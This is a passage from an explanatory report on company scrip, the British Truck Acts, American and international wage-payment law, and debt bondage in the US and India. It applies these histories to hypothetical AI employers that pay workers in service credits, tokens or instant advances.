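Scrip probably did least to stop a miner from moving to another coal company. The new employer would usually have a store too, and could advance him scrip until his first payday. One woman told Greene that her husband could find work almost anywhere and had once moved the family every two or three months. At Stonega, between 16 and 37 percent of the men the company brought in by train from 1910 to 1923 left without working at all, often for other mines. Moving to a factory or farm would have been harder without savings, although Fishback notes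 that many miners did leave the industry.

Strikers had no new employer to give them credit. When miners in southern West Virginia tried to unionize in the early 1900s, companies cut off their credit at the store and evicted them from company houses. A family that usually bought $40 of goods a month could live on $11 in cash for about a week, and then needed help from the union or relatives.

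## Laws that required wages in money

Legislators tried to weaken the company store by regulating the form of wages. Some laws required employers to pay in money, and others allowed scrip but let the holder demand cash for it. Employers often got around these laws by paying late and lending to workers in the meantime. Modern versions of the laws determine whether an AI employer could pay people in credits for its own services. They protect the lowest-paid employees fairly well but barely protect freelancers.

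### The British Truck Acts

The Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay manual workers wholly in coin. A worker paid in goods could still sue for his full wages in money, with nothing deducted for the goods, so a man who had accepted £1 of flour and bacon could also collect £1 in coin. According to Old Mersey Times' *Prescot Watchmakers and the "Truck System" 1871*, an employer also could not sue workers for goods bought at a shop in which he had an interest. Magistrates could fine offenders and give up to £20 of the fine to the informer.

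Some employers wanted Parliament to act against truck. In a debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker described large manufacturers who still paid in cash but were losing business to rivals whose truck payments made labor 25 percent cheaper. These manufacturers asked for protection and meant to adopt truck themselves if they did not get it. A law that binds every employer lets those who want to pay cash do so without being undercut by rivals using truck.

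The Act did not work well for its first half-century. According to Hansard, the home secretary, Henry Bruce, told Parliament in 1870 that he was "quite aware of the continued and systematic evasion of the Act". The Spectator reported that an official inquiry found in 1871 that 147,000 people worked for firms that kept shops and pressed workers to use them. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Martin's statement that the law eliminated truck in England within a few decades, although much of the worst evidence came from Scotland and Wales.

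Employers usually evaded these laws by advancing workers part of their wages and requiring them to spend it in the company's shop, as the Scottish ironworks did. The employer paid both the advance and the rest of the wages in coin, so he had not paid anyone in goods. According to *General Description of the Truck System*, many people in Scotland believed that the courts allowed this as long as workers who shopped elsewhere were threatened only with losing future advances.

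Other employers made workers buy something to get work. A newspaper digest of the inquiry, held by the National Library of New Zealand, describes masters who had "no work" for a man unless he took a watch and worked off the price. One man owed £6 10s for his watch, pawned it for 30s and sold the pawn ticket for 10s, losing more than two-thirds of the price. A local pawnbroker took in over 800 watches in six months.

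Few workers prosecuted their employers. A Scottish miner had to hire a lawyer at his own expense and bring the case in his own name, and he would probably lose his job for doing so. The public prosecutor for the Hamilton district told the inquiry that he would not act even if a miner reported an offense, and that he could remember no other Act of Parliament in the same condition.

The inquiry recommended compulsory weekly pay, a £50 fine for a first offense and independent inspectors. The Spectator thought these measures sound "if the men are to be treated as children", but expected more from trade unions, which could demand double wages from any firm that used truck. The Scottish evidence partly supports the magazine, since truck did not arise where workers had strong unions, but this was little help to workers without a union.

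In 1887, Parliament closed several of the gaps with the Truck Amendment Act. It covered nearly all manual workers and banned fees and interest on advances. It also barred employers from dictating where workers spent their wages, or dismissing them for shopping elsewhere. Inspectors of factories and mines now had a duty to enforce the law, so a worker no longer had to hire a lawyer.

The Acts lasted until 1986, when most employers wanted to pay through banks. The Payment of Wages Act of 1960 had already allowed checks and bank transfers, but only if the worker asked for them, and many manual workers preferred cash. The government called the old laws obsolete. The *Wages Act 1986* (1986) repealed all or part of fifteen measures, including laws that let miners appoint someone to check the weighing of their coal.

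Unions objected that the Truck Acts also protected workers from unfair deductions. The 1986 Act allowed any deduction that the worker's contract authorized or the worker had accepted in writing beforehand. This was weaker protection, because someone who needs a job will sign most contracts. British employers still cannot count vouchers toward the minimum wage, but they can agree with a worker to pay anything above it in a form other than money.

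### Freedom of contract in Pennsylvania

American courts at first resisted such laws. In 1881 Pennsylvania required mines, ironworks and other manufacturers to pay wages at regular intervals and in lawful money. An ironworks in Milton kept paying mainly in store orders, according to *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (2013), a history of the case that followed. The ironworks also cut its pay rate from $4 to $3.60 a ton while counting 2,240 pounds as a ton. A worker named Wigeman sued for $87.67 in unpaid wages.

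The state's supreme court ruled against him in *Godcharles v. Wigeman* (1886) and struck down the law. The judges held that a legislature could not prescribe wage contracts for adults who were legally competent to make their own, and they considered the attempt insulting to workers. The United States Supreme Court cited the case in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

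The court had a point, since some workers may have preferred early pay in store orders to late pay in cash. But a law that workers can sign away is nearly useless, as Pennsylvania had already shown. Its 1868 law set an eight-hour day that applied only if the contract did not say otherwise, so an employer could avoid it by adding one sentence to every contract. Wigeman's employer could have avoided a voluntary rule on wages in the same way.

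Workers who refused the store orders could also lose their jobs. One state legislator read out a circular in which a mining company threatened to discharge men who did not use its store. The state's statisticians found that company stores charged on average almost 17 percent more than other stores. The bookkeeper at a store in Plymouth explained that the store paid the company a 4 percent premium on scrip and therefore charged cash customers 5 percent less, so miners who used scrip were paying for their employer's commission.

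### Scrip that merchants could redeem

Tennessee passed a milder law in 1899. Employers could still issue scrip and store orders, but had to redeem them in cash at face value on a regular payday, or at any time from thirty days after issue. Both the worker and anyone who had bought the scrip honestly could redeem it.

Samuel Harbison, a licensed securities dealer, tested the law against the Knoxville Iron Company (U.S. Supreme Court, 1901). The company paid cash once a month, about twenty days in arrears, but on Saturday afternoons it accepted orders for coal against wages already earned. It paid about three-quarters of its wages this way. Many workers sold the orders to get money to live on. Harbison bought 614 of them, with a face value of $1,678, at 85 cents on the dollar. The company refused to redeem them, and he won $1,702.66 including interest, about $276 more than he had paid.

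The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Knoxville Iron Co. v. Harbison* (1901), with two justices dissenting. It quoted with approval the Tennessee court's description of the Act as "neither prohibitory nor penal". States could therefore require redemption in cash, but the ruling did not oblige them to.

Even this mild rule got workers more money for their coal orders. The orders sold for 75 cents on the dollar before the Act, and Harbison later told his agents to pay 85. A miner who sold $40 of orders would have received $34 instead of $30. Miners who could wait for payday could demand the full $40, but anyone who needed money sooner still lost 15 percent, because the Act did not make payday any earlier.

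West Virginia's first scrip law, from 1887, failed in court because it covered only certain kinds of business. Unions then lobbied for another, as did independent merchants, who were losing customers to the company stores. The law of 1891 allowed scrip only as a promise to pay the stated sum in legal money. The West Virginia Encyclopedia describes the law's penalties as negligible and its enforcement as nonexistent. The law also left employers free to issue scrip as an advance on pay, which is how most miners got it.

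The merchants did benefit somewhat from the law. J. Dennis Atkins, a trader in Mingo County, had bought scrip in pieces worth five cents to a dollar. He sued the Grey Eagle Coal Company for the full $72 and won, according to a judgment on Midpage, a legal research site. Like Harbison, Atkins was in a position to sue because he didn't work for the company and stood to profit from winning.

In 1925 West Virginia passed a new law, written by coal company lobbyists, that made scrip non-transferable. The law reduced the use of scrip in independent stores. It also meant that only the miner could lawfully hold his scrip, which probably excluded the people most likely to sue a coal company.

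### What the Fair Labor Standards Act forbids

The regulations under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal minimum wage law, are narrower than the ban on scrip that many accounts credit to the Act. They list scrip, tokens, coupons and credit cards as improper means of payment, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2012), and J. J. Keller's *Payment in scrip or similar medium not authorized* (2026) has the same wording. For example, an employer that owes a worker $290 at the minimum wage cannot settle the debt with $290 of tokens.

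But the employer may issue tokens during a pay period to track work done or to let workers get meals and other goods. It can then count the reasonable cost of those goods toward the minimum wage, excluding any profit for itself or a closely connected company. Tokens unspent on payday do not count toward the minimum wage, so the employer owes money for them.

The rule has little effect on pay above the minimum wage in weeks without overtime. Suppose someone works 40 hours where the federal minimum of $7.25 applies, so the law requires $290. The employer pays $320 and deducts $60 for groceries that cost it $45. The worker receives $260 in cash and $45 in groceries. That total of $305 is above the minimum, so the employer's $15 profit is lawful. If the pay had been $300, the same deduction would have left the worker with $285, and the employer would owe another $5.

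An employee who earns $600 for the same 40 hours could receive $290 in cash and $310 in company credit without a breach of the federal minimum. State law might forbid this, but many state bans on scrip exempted advances. Scrip had become uncommon by 1947, nine years after the federal Act, but the Act had not abolished it. Martin cites a survey of 260 mines that year in which 17 percent still issued scrip.

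Two other parts of the regulations matter more for AI. Wages must reach the worker "free and clear", so an employer that makes people buy tools for its work breaks the law if the cost cuts into their minimum or overtime pay. An employer also cannot count as wages things that mainly serve its own business. The department's examples include explosives, miners' lamps and electric power for production.

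### Convention 95 and Walmart's vouchers

International law is broader on paper. The International Labour Organisation's *C95 Protection of Wages Convention, 1949* requires employers to pay money wages in legal tender and prohibits payment in vouchers or coupons. Countries can allow employers to pay part of the wage in kind where that is customary or desirable in the industry, provided the goods suit the worker's personal use and are valued fairly. The convention also prohibits employers from limiting how workers spend their wages.

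The convention also says that workers must be free from any coercion to use stores or services that their employer runs. The word "services" seems to include software. Where workers have no alternative, the authorities must make sure that prices are fair or that the shop doesn't operate for profit. Workers who leave a job must receive all the wages they are owed.

The convention's weakness is that it covers only wages that an employer owes to "an employed person" and binds only countries that ratify it. The United States has not ratified it. Britain withdrew in 1983, which allowed it to repeal the Truck Acts.

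Mexico's 1917 constitution abolished company-store payment. Walmart's Mexican subsidiary nevertheless paid part of its workers' wages in vouchers that only its own stores accepted, under what it called a Plan of Social Welfare. In September 2008 Mexico's supreme court found that this violated the constitution and annulled the contract of the worker who had sued, according to JURIST's *Mexico Supreme Court orders Wal-Mart to stop paying workers in store vouchers* (2008). The judges compared the vouchers to the company stores that existed under the dictator Porfirio Díaz.

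The ruling is the clearest modern decision against scrip, but IPS's *They First Asked if I Was Pregnant* (2009) reports that it applied only to that one worker. The rest of Walmart's about 130,000 employees in Mexico would apparently each have needed to bring their own case, and a cashier interviewed by IPS was so afraid of reprisals that she gave a false name and met the reporter in a parking lot. Walmart also paid wages in real money onto a bank card, but the card worked only at cash machines in its stores, so workers had to walk past the shelves to withdraw their pay.

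### Gift cards, platform tokens and stablecoins

Online task work revived payment in store credit. For years, Amazon Mechanical Turk paid workers in many countries only in credit to spend at Amazon. The credit was useful to workers who shopped there, but they couldn't pay rent with it. A worker who sold it for 85 cents on the dollar would have lost as much of their pay as the Knoxville ironworkers did.

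An American employer could not meet the minimum wage with such a balance. California goes further and prohibits paying any part of an employee's wage, however high, in scrip, coupons, cards or anything else redeemable in merchandise or "otherwise than in money", as the law firm Proskauer quotes the statute. But these laws protect employees, and task workers are usually contractors, at least on paper. Contractors can sue for money they were promised, but one who agreed to $10 of store credit has received what the contract provided.

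A platform can also pay workers in a digital token that it issues itself. In March 2021 Decentral Games, which ran a poker platform in a virtual world, announced that it had become the first employer there. OnLabor, a labor law blog, examined whether the company's token payments counted as wages under American law. It assumed that the workers were employees, in which case paying them in the token would raise the same problem as scrip in meeting the minimum wage. Workers who weren't employees would have only their contracts to rely on.

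Such a token may be worse than a gift card because its value depends on the platform's success. If the platform fails, its workers lose their jobs and any savings they hold in the token together. A coal company's scrip carried a similar risk, but most miners spent it within days.

Stablecoins are much closer to money. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins might be the easiest way for an AI agent that cannot open a bank account to pay people. If workers can convert the coins to dollars immediately and at no cost, they can quit as easily as workers paid in dollars.

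Whether an employer can pay wages in stablecoins is less clear. Toku's *Stablecoin Payroll in the United States* (2025) says American law allows it when employees consent and the employer meets its tax obligations, but Toku sells stablecoin payroll services. The law firm Proskauer is more cautious about cryptocurrency in general. California requires that a payment instrument be payable in cash on demand, without discount, at a business address in the state, and Maryland requires United States currency. Another law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth, suggests using cryptocurrency only for payments that wage laws don't cover, such as discretionary bonuses.

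An employee who never agreed to be paid in stablecoins therefore has reasonable protection, especially in a state like Maryland. A contractor can agree to such payment anywhere. This would do most contractors little harm, unless the employer issued the coin itself and could delay or refuse redemption, which would make the coin a new form of scrip.

### AI credits as part of the salary

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he could imagine giving every engineer an annual budget of AI tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and charge for usage of their models. The budget would be worth about half of base pay, on top of salary, according to Fortune (2026). By May he was doing this, and said he would "go ape" if engineers didn't use at least that much, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

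Huang's threat suggests that the tokens are a work tool, not pay. An engineer who earns $300,000 and must use $150,000 of computing on Nvidia's projects still earns $300,000. Skila AI makes the same argument in a commentary, comparing the tokens to a company laptop. It describes them as credits that engineers cannot sell or transfer and that expire when the engineer leaves. It gives no source for these terms, but they would be normal for a work budget.

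By the test used earlier for company housing, a budget like this doesn't keep anyone from quitting, because workers expect to give up access to a tool when they leave, and their next employer will probably provide its own. Nvidia also couldn't count the budget toward the minimum wage, since computing for company projects closely resembles the electric power in the Labor Department's list, though that hardly matters for engineers on six-figure salaries.

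The situation changes if the credits are for the worker's own use and replace part of the wage. Suppose an AI company pays $20 an hour, $15 in cash and $5 in credit for its services, and cancels any unspent credit when someone leaves. After 400 hours, a worker who has spent none of the credit would forfeit $2,000 by quitting. If the worker values the credit at face value, leaving costs as much as in the first example in this report, even without a penalty clause.

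The federal wage rules would not stop this in a week without overtime, because $15 in cash is more than twice the minimum. Foley & Lardner's *Compensating Employees With Equity Alone Likely Violates the Fair Labor Standards Act* describes the same rule for company shares, which an employer can offer only on top of the required cash wage. If the cash fell below the minimum, the company might try to count the credits toward the minimum as goods, but it could count only what they cost to supply. For a service priced at $5 that costs $1 to run, it could count at most $1.

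California's ban would probably cover the $5, since the worker can redeem that part of the wage only in services. An employer there would be in a stronger position if it described the credits as a free benefit and advertised the job at $15. No court seems to have decided yet how to distinguish a benefit of this kind from wages. In a country that applies Convention 95, the worker could also argue that the company must pay all wages due when the job ends. A contractor could not rely on either rule.

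### When the AI employer is also the shop

The company that runs an AI employer may sell services that its workers need, such as a model that writes their reports or software that finds them tasks. If the workers are employees, the simplest lawful way to do this is to pay them in money and offer the service at its ordinary price, so that they can buy it, use a rival's or go without. The company might still earn back a good part of its wage bill, as coal companies did, but the workers could save their pay and leave.

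The employer could also require employees to buy the service for their work. Federal rules allow this as long as the cost doesn't reduce their minimum or overtime pay. If a worker earned $600 in 40 hours, the employer could make them spend $100 a week on its own software, because the remaining $500 would still be well above the federal minimum of $290. California would make the employer reimburse necessary work expenses, so it would gain nothing from the requirement there.

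Pressure to shop with an employer is harder to prove when no written rule requires it. The storekeeper at the Carnbroe works in Scotland had to compare slips from the cash office with the store's books to learn who was shopping elsewhere. A company that pays its workers and sells to them already has both sets of records, and its AI could give better shifts to workers who buy more. The British Act of 1887 would have made it illegal to dismiss a manual worker for shopping elsewhere, and Convention 95 forbids any coercion to use the employer's services. American federal wage rules have no equivalent protection for pay above the minimum wage.

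The company would have the most freedom with contractors. It could pay them entirely in credits, require them to subscribe before they get tasks, and deduct the subscription price from their earnings. Competition law might prevent a dominant company from tying work to a subscription, and a court might decide that the contractors were really employees. Otherwise, their main protection would be their ability to refuse the terms.

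A newer treaty may eventually help them. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organisation adopted Convention 193 on platform work, which covers self-employed people as well as employees, according to Eurofound (2026). It sets binding principles on pay transparency, social security and management by algorithm. Countries must first ratify it and put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*).

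Many contractors could not pay for a subscription before they had earned anything. An AI employer could advance them the price and deduct it from their pay for their first tasks, much as the watch masters did. If the tasks ran out before the contractors had repaid the advance, they would still owe the rest.

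## Debt that had to be worked off

An advance that an employer recovers from wages is an ordinary loan as long as the worker can repay it and is free to repay it from other earnings. It becomes debt bondage when neither is true. American law banned forcing workers to work off a debt but did not cancel the debt. India's law did both, though officials have seldom enforced the law.

### When a debt never shrinks

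Suppose a worker owes 500, earns 400 a month and pays the employer 390 of that for food, housing and other necessities. That leaves 10 a month for the debt. At 3 percent monthly interest, the worker is charged 15 in the first month, so the debt grows by 5. After a year the worker owes 571. At 1 percent, the first month's interest is 5, so the debt shrinks, and the worker clears it in about 70 months.

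The debt shrinks only if

debt × monthly interest rate < wage − purchases and deductions

A worker who can repay 10 a month at 3 percent monthly interest can never clear a debt larger than 333. The employer sets almost every number in this formula and usually keeps the accounts too. The table starts with the loan at 1 percent a month, which takes 70 months to clear, and changes one thing at a time.

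| What the employer changes | Months to clear the debt |
|---|---|
| Advance: lends 900 instead of 500 | 231 |
| Interest: charges 2 percent a month instead of 1 | never |
| Prices: charges 395 for the same necessities | never |
| Deductions: takes 3 a month for tools | 126 |
| Bookkeeping: adds one false entry of 100 at the start | 92 |

The worker has so little to spare that a price rise of just 1.3 percent makes the debt permanent. The company stores of southern West Virginia charged 4.2 percent more than nearby shops, which was a small pay cut but looks worse when the worker is in debt. If the 390 in the example includes such a markup, paying the nearby shops' prices would leave the worker another 16 a month, enough to clear even the loan at 3 percent in two and a half years.

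Bad luck can have the same effect as an employer's manipulation. If the worker with the 1 percent loan falls ill and loses half of the first month's pay, the debt rises to 695 and takes another ten years to clear.

An employer can profit from a loan even if the worker never repays it. If other farms pay 450 a month, an employer who lends a worker 500 and holds the worker's pay at 400 saves 50 a month and recovers the loan within ten months. Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, quotes a 1947 account of Indian landlords who did not want their laborers to pay off their debts. The laborers treated the loans as income. In an earlier model by Amit Bhaduri, which Genicot summarizes, such landlords might oppose better farming methods because tenants with larger harvests would borrow less.

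The debt alone doesn't keep the worker from leaving, however. A worker who owes 500 at 3 percent could take the job at 450, put 60 a month toward the debt and clear it in ten months. The worker owes the money whether they stay or go, so it isn't a cost of leaving in the sense used earlier. To keep the worker, the employer has to prevent the move or make the whole debt due on the day the worker quits.

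### Why people accept bondage

Genicot's model explains why people agree to bondage, and why they could still be better off if nobody were allowed to offer it. In the model, landless village workers earn a wage at harvest and nothing in the lean season. They cannot save, so they must borrow to eat. Conditions were similar in rural India in the 1970s, where by one estimate a laborer could find only 215 days of paid work a year. In a 1978 survey of ten states, 63 percent of bonded laborers had no land, and 55 percent of their loans were for basics such as food, clothes and medical treatment.

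The workers can borrow from a local lender or from a landlord. The lender has no collateral to seize and can't afford to enforce a contract in court, so its only threat is to refuse future loans. The landlord feeds a worker through the lean season in return for work at harvest. He can deduct what the worker owes before paying any wages, so he doesn't have to rely on the worker's willingness to repay.

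A borrower repays the lender only if losing future credit would hurt more than paying. Without the landlord, borrowers repay because a defaulter would go hungry every lean season. Once the landlord offers food in exchange for bondage, a defaulter can turn to him instead. The lender foresees that borrowers will default and stops lending, so workers bond themselves to the landlord because nobody else will feed them.

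In Genicot's numerical example, the harvest wage is 2, lenders charge 11 percent on a loan, and workers value each season at 90 percent of the one before. Without bondage, a worker borrows 0.95 for the lean season, repays 1.05 at harvest and has 0.95 left to live on. If a landlord offers bonded labor at 0.88 a season, a borrower can default, live on the full 2 for one harvest, and then live on 0.88 a season. Workers this impatient prefer that to 0.95 every season, so no one will lend to them and they all end up with 0.88.

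Genicot puts the harm at a 137 percent fall in utility, but that figure depends on how the model scales satisfaction. Measured in food, the workers lose about 7 percent. The landlord could have offered them up to 0.95 without making a loss. If a government enforced a ban on bondage, defaulters would again have no alternative, so borrowers would repay and competing lenders would give the workers 0.95.

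### Whether a ban takes away the only credit

Opponents of a ban argue that workers who choose bondage must prefer it to their alternatives, and that without it they may have nothing to eat in the lean season. Some historical evidence supports this. Genicot quotes a British letter of 1825 and an Indian gazetteer of 1877 that describe bonded laborers as better off than free laborers of the same caste or clan. Where governments enforced bans weakly, many freed workers went back to their masters.

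This evidence fits Genicot's model just as well. Once lenders have withdrawn, bondage is better than having no credit, so a worker whom the law frees before the lenders return has good reason to go back into bondage. The old reports show which of these two options workers preferred, but not whether a firm ban would have given them the option of credit without bondage.

In T. N. Srinivasan's 1989 model, banning bonded labor would hurt the laborers. The model assumes that landlords turn away anyone who has defaulted on a lender. Defaulters therefore lose all credit, which lets lenders keep lending. Bondage is then just an extra option for laborers. Genicot replies that a landlord has no reason to turn away a worker with nowhere else to go. This is probably true of most landlords, though some might take a default as a sign that the worker would run away from them too.

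Genicot's own result also holds only under certain conditions. If harvest wages are very low, lenders will refuse the workers even under a ban, so the ban does not help them. The landlord must also be able to commit to decent terms for workers who default. Otherwise he will offer them the bare minimum, workers will fear default again, and lenders will return. He would then have to match the lenders' terms, so the option of bondage could only help the workers.

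The employer might still get around this by offering borrowers a bribe to default. If lenders knew he could afford the bribe, they would refuse to lend, and he would never have to pay it. The workers would end up with the bare minimum.

All these versions assume that workers know the terms they accept. But a borrower may not be able to tell an honest landlord from one who will add false entries to the account. Someone who expects to clear a loan in a year and finds after five years that it has grown did not choose the bondage that followed. A ban would protect this person even if it brought no new lenders to the village.

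### American peonage and the criminal courts

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States in 1865, except as punishment for crime. In 1867 Congress passed the Peonage Act, which voided every state law or custom that enforced labor in payment of a debt, even if the debtor had agreed to it. Anyone who held a person in peonage faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000 or one to five years in prison.

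The Supreme Court explained in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905) that a debtor may promise to work off a debt, and may owe damages for breaking the promise, but must be free to quit at any time. Several states then used the ban's exception for crime to punish workers who quit.

In Alabama, quitting a job without repaying an advance was enough for a jury to infer that the worker had meant to cheat his employer from the start. In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey took a $15 advance from the Riverside Company and agreed to work on its farm for a year at $12 a month. The company would keep $1.25 of his pay each month to recover the advance, without interest, by the end of the year. Bailey left after little more than a month without repaying the debt. The state's courts did not let him testify about his intentions, and the jury convicted him. He faced a $30 fine plus costs, or 136 days of hard labor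 if he didn't pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this presumption of fraud in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). The majority reasoned that since a state could not jail people for failing to work off a debt, it could not jail them by calling that failure fraud. Bailey might owe the company damages, but the company could not force him to work.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He argued that liability for damages also pushes people to keep their promises, and that a fine only adds to a motive the law already supplies. If the contract was fair, he saw no reason for the state not to back it. Holmes had a point about damages, which employers later used to discourage quitting. But criminal punishment can be much harsher than damages. The jury put the company's loss in Bailey's case at $15, and a man who could not pay that in a civil case would have kept his freedom.

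Alabama also let private employers pay convicts' fines in return for labor. Ed Rivers, convicted of petty theft, owed a $15 fine and $43.75 in costs. A farmer named J. A. Reynolds paid the $58.75, and Rivers agreed to work it off at $6 a month, which would take almost ten months. If he had served his sentence instead, he would have done at most 68 days of hard labor.

Rivers stopped work after a month. Reynolds had him arrested for breaking the contract, and the court fined Rivers one cent and charged him $87.05 in costs. A second farmer, G. W. Broughton, paid the fine and costs, and in return Rivers had to work for him for more than 14 months. The court costs lengthened Rivers's service more than any interest rate in the earlier example did.

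In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court compared this to "an ever-turning wheel of servitude". A state may make convicts work as punishment, but Rivers was working to repay Reynolds, under threat of another arrest. The court held that this was peonage and that the farmers could be prosecuted. Even Holmes agreed, because he thought Alabama's laws would inevitably lead to longer and longer contracts.

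Florida kept passing laws like Alabama's after the courts had rejected them. It copied the presumption of fraud in 1907, dropped it in 1913 after *Bailey*, restored it in 1919, and re-enacted it in 1941 and 1943. Florida arrested a man named Pollock under this law in January 1943 because he had taken a $5 advance and not worked it off. He could not read, had no lawyer, and pleaded guilty because he believed quitting while in debt was a crime. The judge sentenced him to a $100 fine, or 60 days in jail if he could not pay.

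Florida argued that the presumption had played no part in the case, since Pollock had pleaded guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) because the threat of automatic conviction had probably led him to plead guilty. An appeal required a bond of $500, a hundred times the debt, so few people in his position could have appealed. The court ruled that no state could make quitting work any part of a crime. It described "the right to change employers" as workers' main defense against bad pay and conditions.

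The court also had evidence from Maine that removing the presumption would not be enough. In 1907 the state made it a crime to take an advance for lumber work and then leave with intent to defraud. Agents in Boston recruited men, often immigrants, and told them the camps were near a town. Some then had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest, already in debt for transport and supplies. Prosecutors were supposed to prove fraud, but local justices convicted men just for leaving before they had repaid their employers. One jail was soon crowded with these men, and foremen could keep the others at work by mentioning the law.

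After *Pollock*, American employers could no longer have the police bring back a worker who had quit in debt, but they could still sue for the money.

### India's abolition of bonded labor

India went further than the United States. Its government banned bonded labor by emergency ordinance in October 1975, and Parliament followed with the Bonded Labour System (Abolition) Act of 1976. Human Rights Law Network's *Bonded Labor in India* (2018) quotes the central clause, under which every bonded laborer would "stand freed and discharged from any obligation to render any bonded labour". The Act also cancelled the workers' debts, so landlords could not sue them for repayment after they were freed.

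The Act makes it an offense to advance a bonded debt as well as to enforce one, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *The Bonded Labour System (Abolition) Act, 1976*. American peonage law, by contrast, applies only when someone compels a debtor to work. Committees in each district were supposed to help enforce the Indian law and keep freed workers from falling back into bondage.

CBGA's *Assessing Budgetary Priorities for the Rehabilitation of Bonded Labour* (2021) reports that the Act had little impact in practice and that courts hardly ever convicted offenders. It attributes this to operational difficulties and delays in proceedings before district magistrates. The lack of convictions slowed help for freed workers.

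India released 315,302 people from bonded labour between 1978 and January 2023, or about 7,000 a year, according to official figures cited in IDR's *Why does India still have a bonded labour problem*. The government says 94 percent of them received rehabilitation, but it has not found most of the people in bondage. In 2016 it set a target of releasing 18.4 million people by 2030, and it has since released an average of 4,696 a year. At that pace, it would need about 3,900 years to reach the target. In 2023–24 India reportedly rehabilitated only 468 people, according to The Mooknayak's *The Afterlife of Bondage*.

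The size of the remaining problem depends on the definition. *The Changing Nature of Bonded Labour in India* (Centre for Equity Studies, 2020) cites an estimate by the sociologist Jan Breman that debt traps about a tenth of the workforce, or close to 50 million people. Many of them might not meet the legal definition of a bonded laborer. But even the government's much lower target makes it hard to believe that releases have fallen because bondage has almost disappeared.

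In Genicot's model, lenders return if bondage is no longer available. India's experience cannot settle the argument over the model, because bondage was still available in much of the country. It does show that cancelling a debt on paper gives little protection to a worker who will need another advance next season and whose landlord has little reason to fear a conviction.

### Paying to quit

A stay-or-pay clause relies on the civil liability that *Bailey* left in place. Workers can't be jailed for quitting early, but their employer can charge them for it. The employer might describe the charge as the cost of training, recruitment or a visa, or as damages. Unlike the loan in the first example, which the worker owed in any case, this debt arises only if the worker leaves early.

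How strongly the clause holds a worker depends on how the bill shrinks over time. Suppose a worker must pay $2,000 for leaving within 1,000 hours and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. At the start, the clause is worth $2 an hour to the employer, as in the earlier calculation. If the bill falls steadily as the worker completes the hours, that value stays the same. If the full $2,000 remains due until the last day, the hourly value rises as fewer hours remain. With 100 hours left, paying the bill would cost the worker as much as working those hours for no pay.

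Employers have a reasonable case for some of these clauses. A hospital that pays for an employee's nursing degree may lose its investment if the new nurse leaves the next week, and might not offer the degree without a right to repayment. The case is much weaker for training that is useful only to the employer. A worker who spends a week learning a company's in-house software gains no skill that other employers would pay for, so the charge mainly discourages quitting.

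Nurses recruited from abroad have argued in court that such terms amount to forced labor. Filipino nurses at nursing homes in New York had contracts that required them to pay up to $25,000 if they left early, which is five months' pay for someone earning $60,000 a year. In *Paguirigan v. Prompt Nursing Employment Agency* (2019), a federal judge ruled that the threat of this payment violated the forced-labor law that Congress passed in 2000. That law covers threats of serious harm, including financial harm, that would compel a reasonable person in the same situation to keep working.

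This law fills part of the gap that Holmes noticed, because it treats a large enough civil penalty as compulsion. But workers have to go to court to find out whether a penalty is large enough. A $2,000 charge might not count, even though it could keep a low-paid worker with no savings from quitting.

### California's and New York's bans

California removed much of this uncertainty with *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025). For contracts made on or after January 1, 2026, an employer may not require a worker to pay a debt because the working relationship ends. It also may not start or resume collecting a debt, or charge a penalty, fee or cost, for that reason. Forbidden charges include visa expenses, lost profits and the cost of hiring a replacement. A forbidden term is void, whatever the amount.

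The exceptions cover cases where the worker got something of lasting value or had a real choice. An employer can reclaim tuition for a degree from an accredited outside institution, but only if the job doesn't require the degree and the worker signed a separate contract. It can also reclaim part of a signing bonus from someone who quits within two years. A worker who received a $6,000 bonus for two years and leaves after 18 months owes at most $1,500, without interest. The employer must have given the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer and the option of receiving the bonus at the end instead.

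Workers can sue for their actual losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An employer that puts an illegal $2,000 exit fee in a hundred contracts therefore risks at least $500,000. One worker can sue on behalf of the rest. Enforcement also doesn't depend on a public prosecutor, a dependence that weakened the British Truck Acts.

New York has narrowed its Trapped at Work Act. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 protected independent contractors, interns and volunteers as well as employees. The New York State Senate's *S. 8822* (2026), the Senate version of an amendment she signed in February 2026, limits the act to employees. It also adds exceptions for bonuses, relocation assistance and other payments that don't depend on job performance.

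The current text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibiting the use of employment promissory notes and other similar provisions* (2026) bans employers from making workers promise, as a condition of employment, to pay if the job ends before a stated time. Employers can reclaim tuition for credentials that are useful elsewhere, but not the cost of instruction in their own software, so an AI company could not use this exception to charge New York employees for learning its system.

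Lawyers disagree about when the ban begins. The official text gives December 19, 2026, as do Krasker and Ronen (2026) in *New York and New Jersey Employment Law*. Paglialonga and Piccigallo (2026), in *New York Enacts Chapter Amendment to "Trapped at Work Act"*, reach the same date by counting a year from the signing of the original Act. But Lada and Param (2026), in *New York Amends Trapped at Work Act*, give February 13, 2027, a year after the amendment. Mondaq's *New York Trapped at Work Act Amended to Change Effective Date* reports that the sponsor's office confirmed the later date. The December date seems better supported, because the amendment rewrote the original Act's starting date. The ban was not yet in force in early December 2026 on either reading.

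Enforcement in New York will probably be weaker than in California. The state can fine an employer $1,000 to $5,000 for each employee affected, but employees cannot sue over the clause. They can file a complaint or wait for the employer to sue them. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) lets employees who win such a case recover their legal fees, but many people would pay or stay in the job rather than be sued.

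### Instant advances from an AI employer

An AI employer could lend without a storekeeper or a ledger. If it paid wages onto its own card, it could see when each worker usually ran out of money, offer an advance that evening, and deduct it from the next payment. Workers might be grateful, because a small loan on the day a car breaks down could save someone's job.

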